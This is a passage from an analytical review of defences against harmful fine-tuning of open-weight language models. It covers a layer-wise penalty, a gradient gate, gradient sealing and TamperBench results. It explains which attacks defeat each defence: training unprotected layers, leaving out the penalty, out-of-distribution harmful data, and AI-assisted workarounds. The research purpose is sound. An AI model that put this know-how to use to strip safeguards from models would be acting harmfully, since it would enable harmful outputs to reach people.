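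The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four ordinary tasks, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. On average, 70.7% of the model's answers to harmful prompts were harmful after normal fine-tuning and 5.68% with the penalty. Task accuracy was about the same. A single anchor was almost as effective as eight, apparently because the final hidden states of different harmful prompts lie close together. But the anchors, the attacker's examples and the test prompts all came from BeaverTails, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the penalty works on harmful data from other sources.

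The penalty's effect depended heavily on the layer where the researchers placed it. With the penalty at layer 2, 76.8% of answers were harmful, compared with 55.9% at layer 30 and 5.8% at layer 32, the last layer. Later layers could evidently rebuild the harmful behaviour when an earlier one was constrained. This counts against moving Huang and colleagues' gate to a middle layer, even though harm may be easier to recognise there.

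Like GuardSpace, the method works only if the provider controls the training run, since an attacker with the weights can leave out the penalty. Such an attacker can also train the output layer, which is held fixed in the argument.

### How the gate and gradient sealing would fare

Training can restore harmful behaviour by many routes, but this redundancy doesn't help an attacker if an intact gate blocks all the harmful examples, because those examples then don't train the layers before the gate. Once some harmful examples get past it, training can use any of those routes.

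Huang and colleagues tested whether the gate kept blocking harmful examples as further training shifted the model's hidden states, but they didn't report how often the model complied with harmful requests in those runs. Harmful behaviour can return without the hidden states moving any further, so a gate could still block every reference example after the model had learned to comply from other data.

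Here is how the gate stands against each kind of departure:

| Departure | Position of Huang and colleagues | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Different data | Concede that uncovered examples, or small changes in format, can defeat it | Only harmful examples from the same collections |
| Longer training | Expect the gate to hold while it blocks all harmful examples | Follows from the mechanism if the attacker has no other data |
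| Altered starting point | Don't discuss it | None |
| Removal of the component | Exclude it | A preliminary attempt at fusion |
| Training other than on written examples | Make no claim | None |
| No training | Outside the gate's purpose | The gate leaves the model's answers unchanged |

The experiments tested only attacks that train the last five Transformer layers. They didn't test training the whole model, or training the output layer, which the gate doesn't protect.

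Using different data is probably the most important of these changes among attackers who leave the gate in place, because it requires no knowledge of the defence. According to Huang and colleagues, harmful examples that escape the gate would gradually distort the arrangement of hidden states it relies on, and other harmful examples would then escape too. They suggest softer blocking for future work. A softer gate might handle borderline examples better, but it would resist long training less well than the present gate. If it let through 1% of the gradient, about 100 small updates on an example under plain gradient descent would teach the model as much as one update does without a gate.

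*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* uses a broader threat model, in which the attacker can choose the training objective, optimiser and schedule. It requires that no attack in the chosen class succeed, but its definition assumes that the attacker's examples come from the same distribution as the defender's. Experiments can test only a few attacks in any class, so they can disprove the claim that none succeeds but cannot prove it.

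The redundancy argument applies more directly to sealing than to the gate, because sealing closes selected channels and leaves the rest of the network open. The defender can partly predict which channels an attack will use. In one test, channels were ranked by how much they reacted to the defender's examples, and ranked again during a later attack on different facts about the same invented authors. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.617, which is well above chance, but the defender would still miss many channels. This is consistent with the earlier finding that most of the learning took place outside the selected channels.

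No outside group appears to have published a test of either defence. Both papers are recent, from August and September 2026, and neither Zloczower and colleagues nor *TamperBench* examined either method. Huang and colleagues have released their code, so others could run the missing tests on the gate.

### Is delay enough?

Defenders can reply that they never claimed to meet the standard used in these studies. A defence that fails against a determined attacker may still stop someone who downloads an off-the-shelf training program and tries it only once. Huang and colleagues make a version of this argument when they limit their claims to attackers with one processor and about a hundred examples.

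*TamperBench* also tested defences against a deliberately weak attack, which was short and used very little harmful data. With Booster's settings tuned for that attack, harmfulness on Qwen3-8B ended at 0.07 instead of 0.56. The improvement on a Llama model was smaller, from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness still ended at 0.82 or higher with the tuned defences. So a defence that fails against strong attackers can still protect some models against weak ones.

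Lost capability can also deter attackers. An attacker gains little from a model as damaged as the Qwen3 model in Zloczower and colleagues' experiments, even though that model answered more harmful requests than before.

How much harm this prevents depends on who would cause it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the costs and benefits of releasing open weights, which requires knowing how many attackers depend on easy public access and how much harm they would do. The paper lists this among six quantities that nobody has measured. A short delay could prevent a lot of harm if most of it comes from unskilled people acting on impulse, but would prevent very little if most comes from a few persistent groups or from people who download what those groups produce.

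AI assistance may also reduce the number of attackers whom delay can stop. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out that an attacker may have a model that can help engineer a way around a safeguard. Tamper resistance then depends mostly on how many resources that work takes. Finding out why a training run has no effect used to take some expertise, but people now give this kind of problem to coding assistants.
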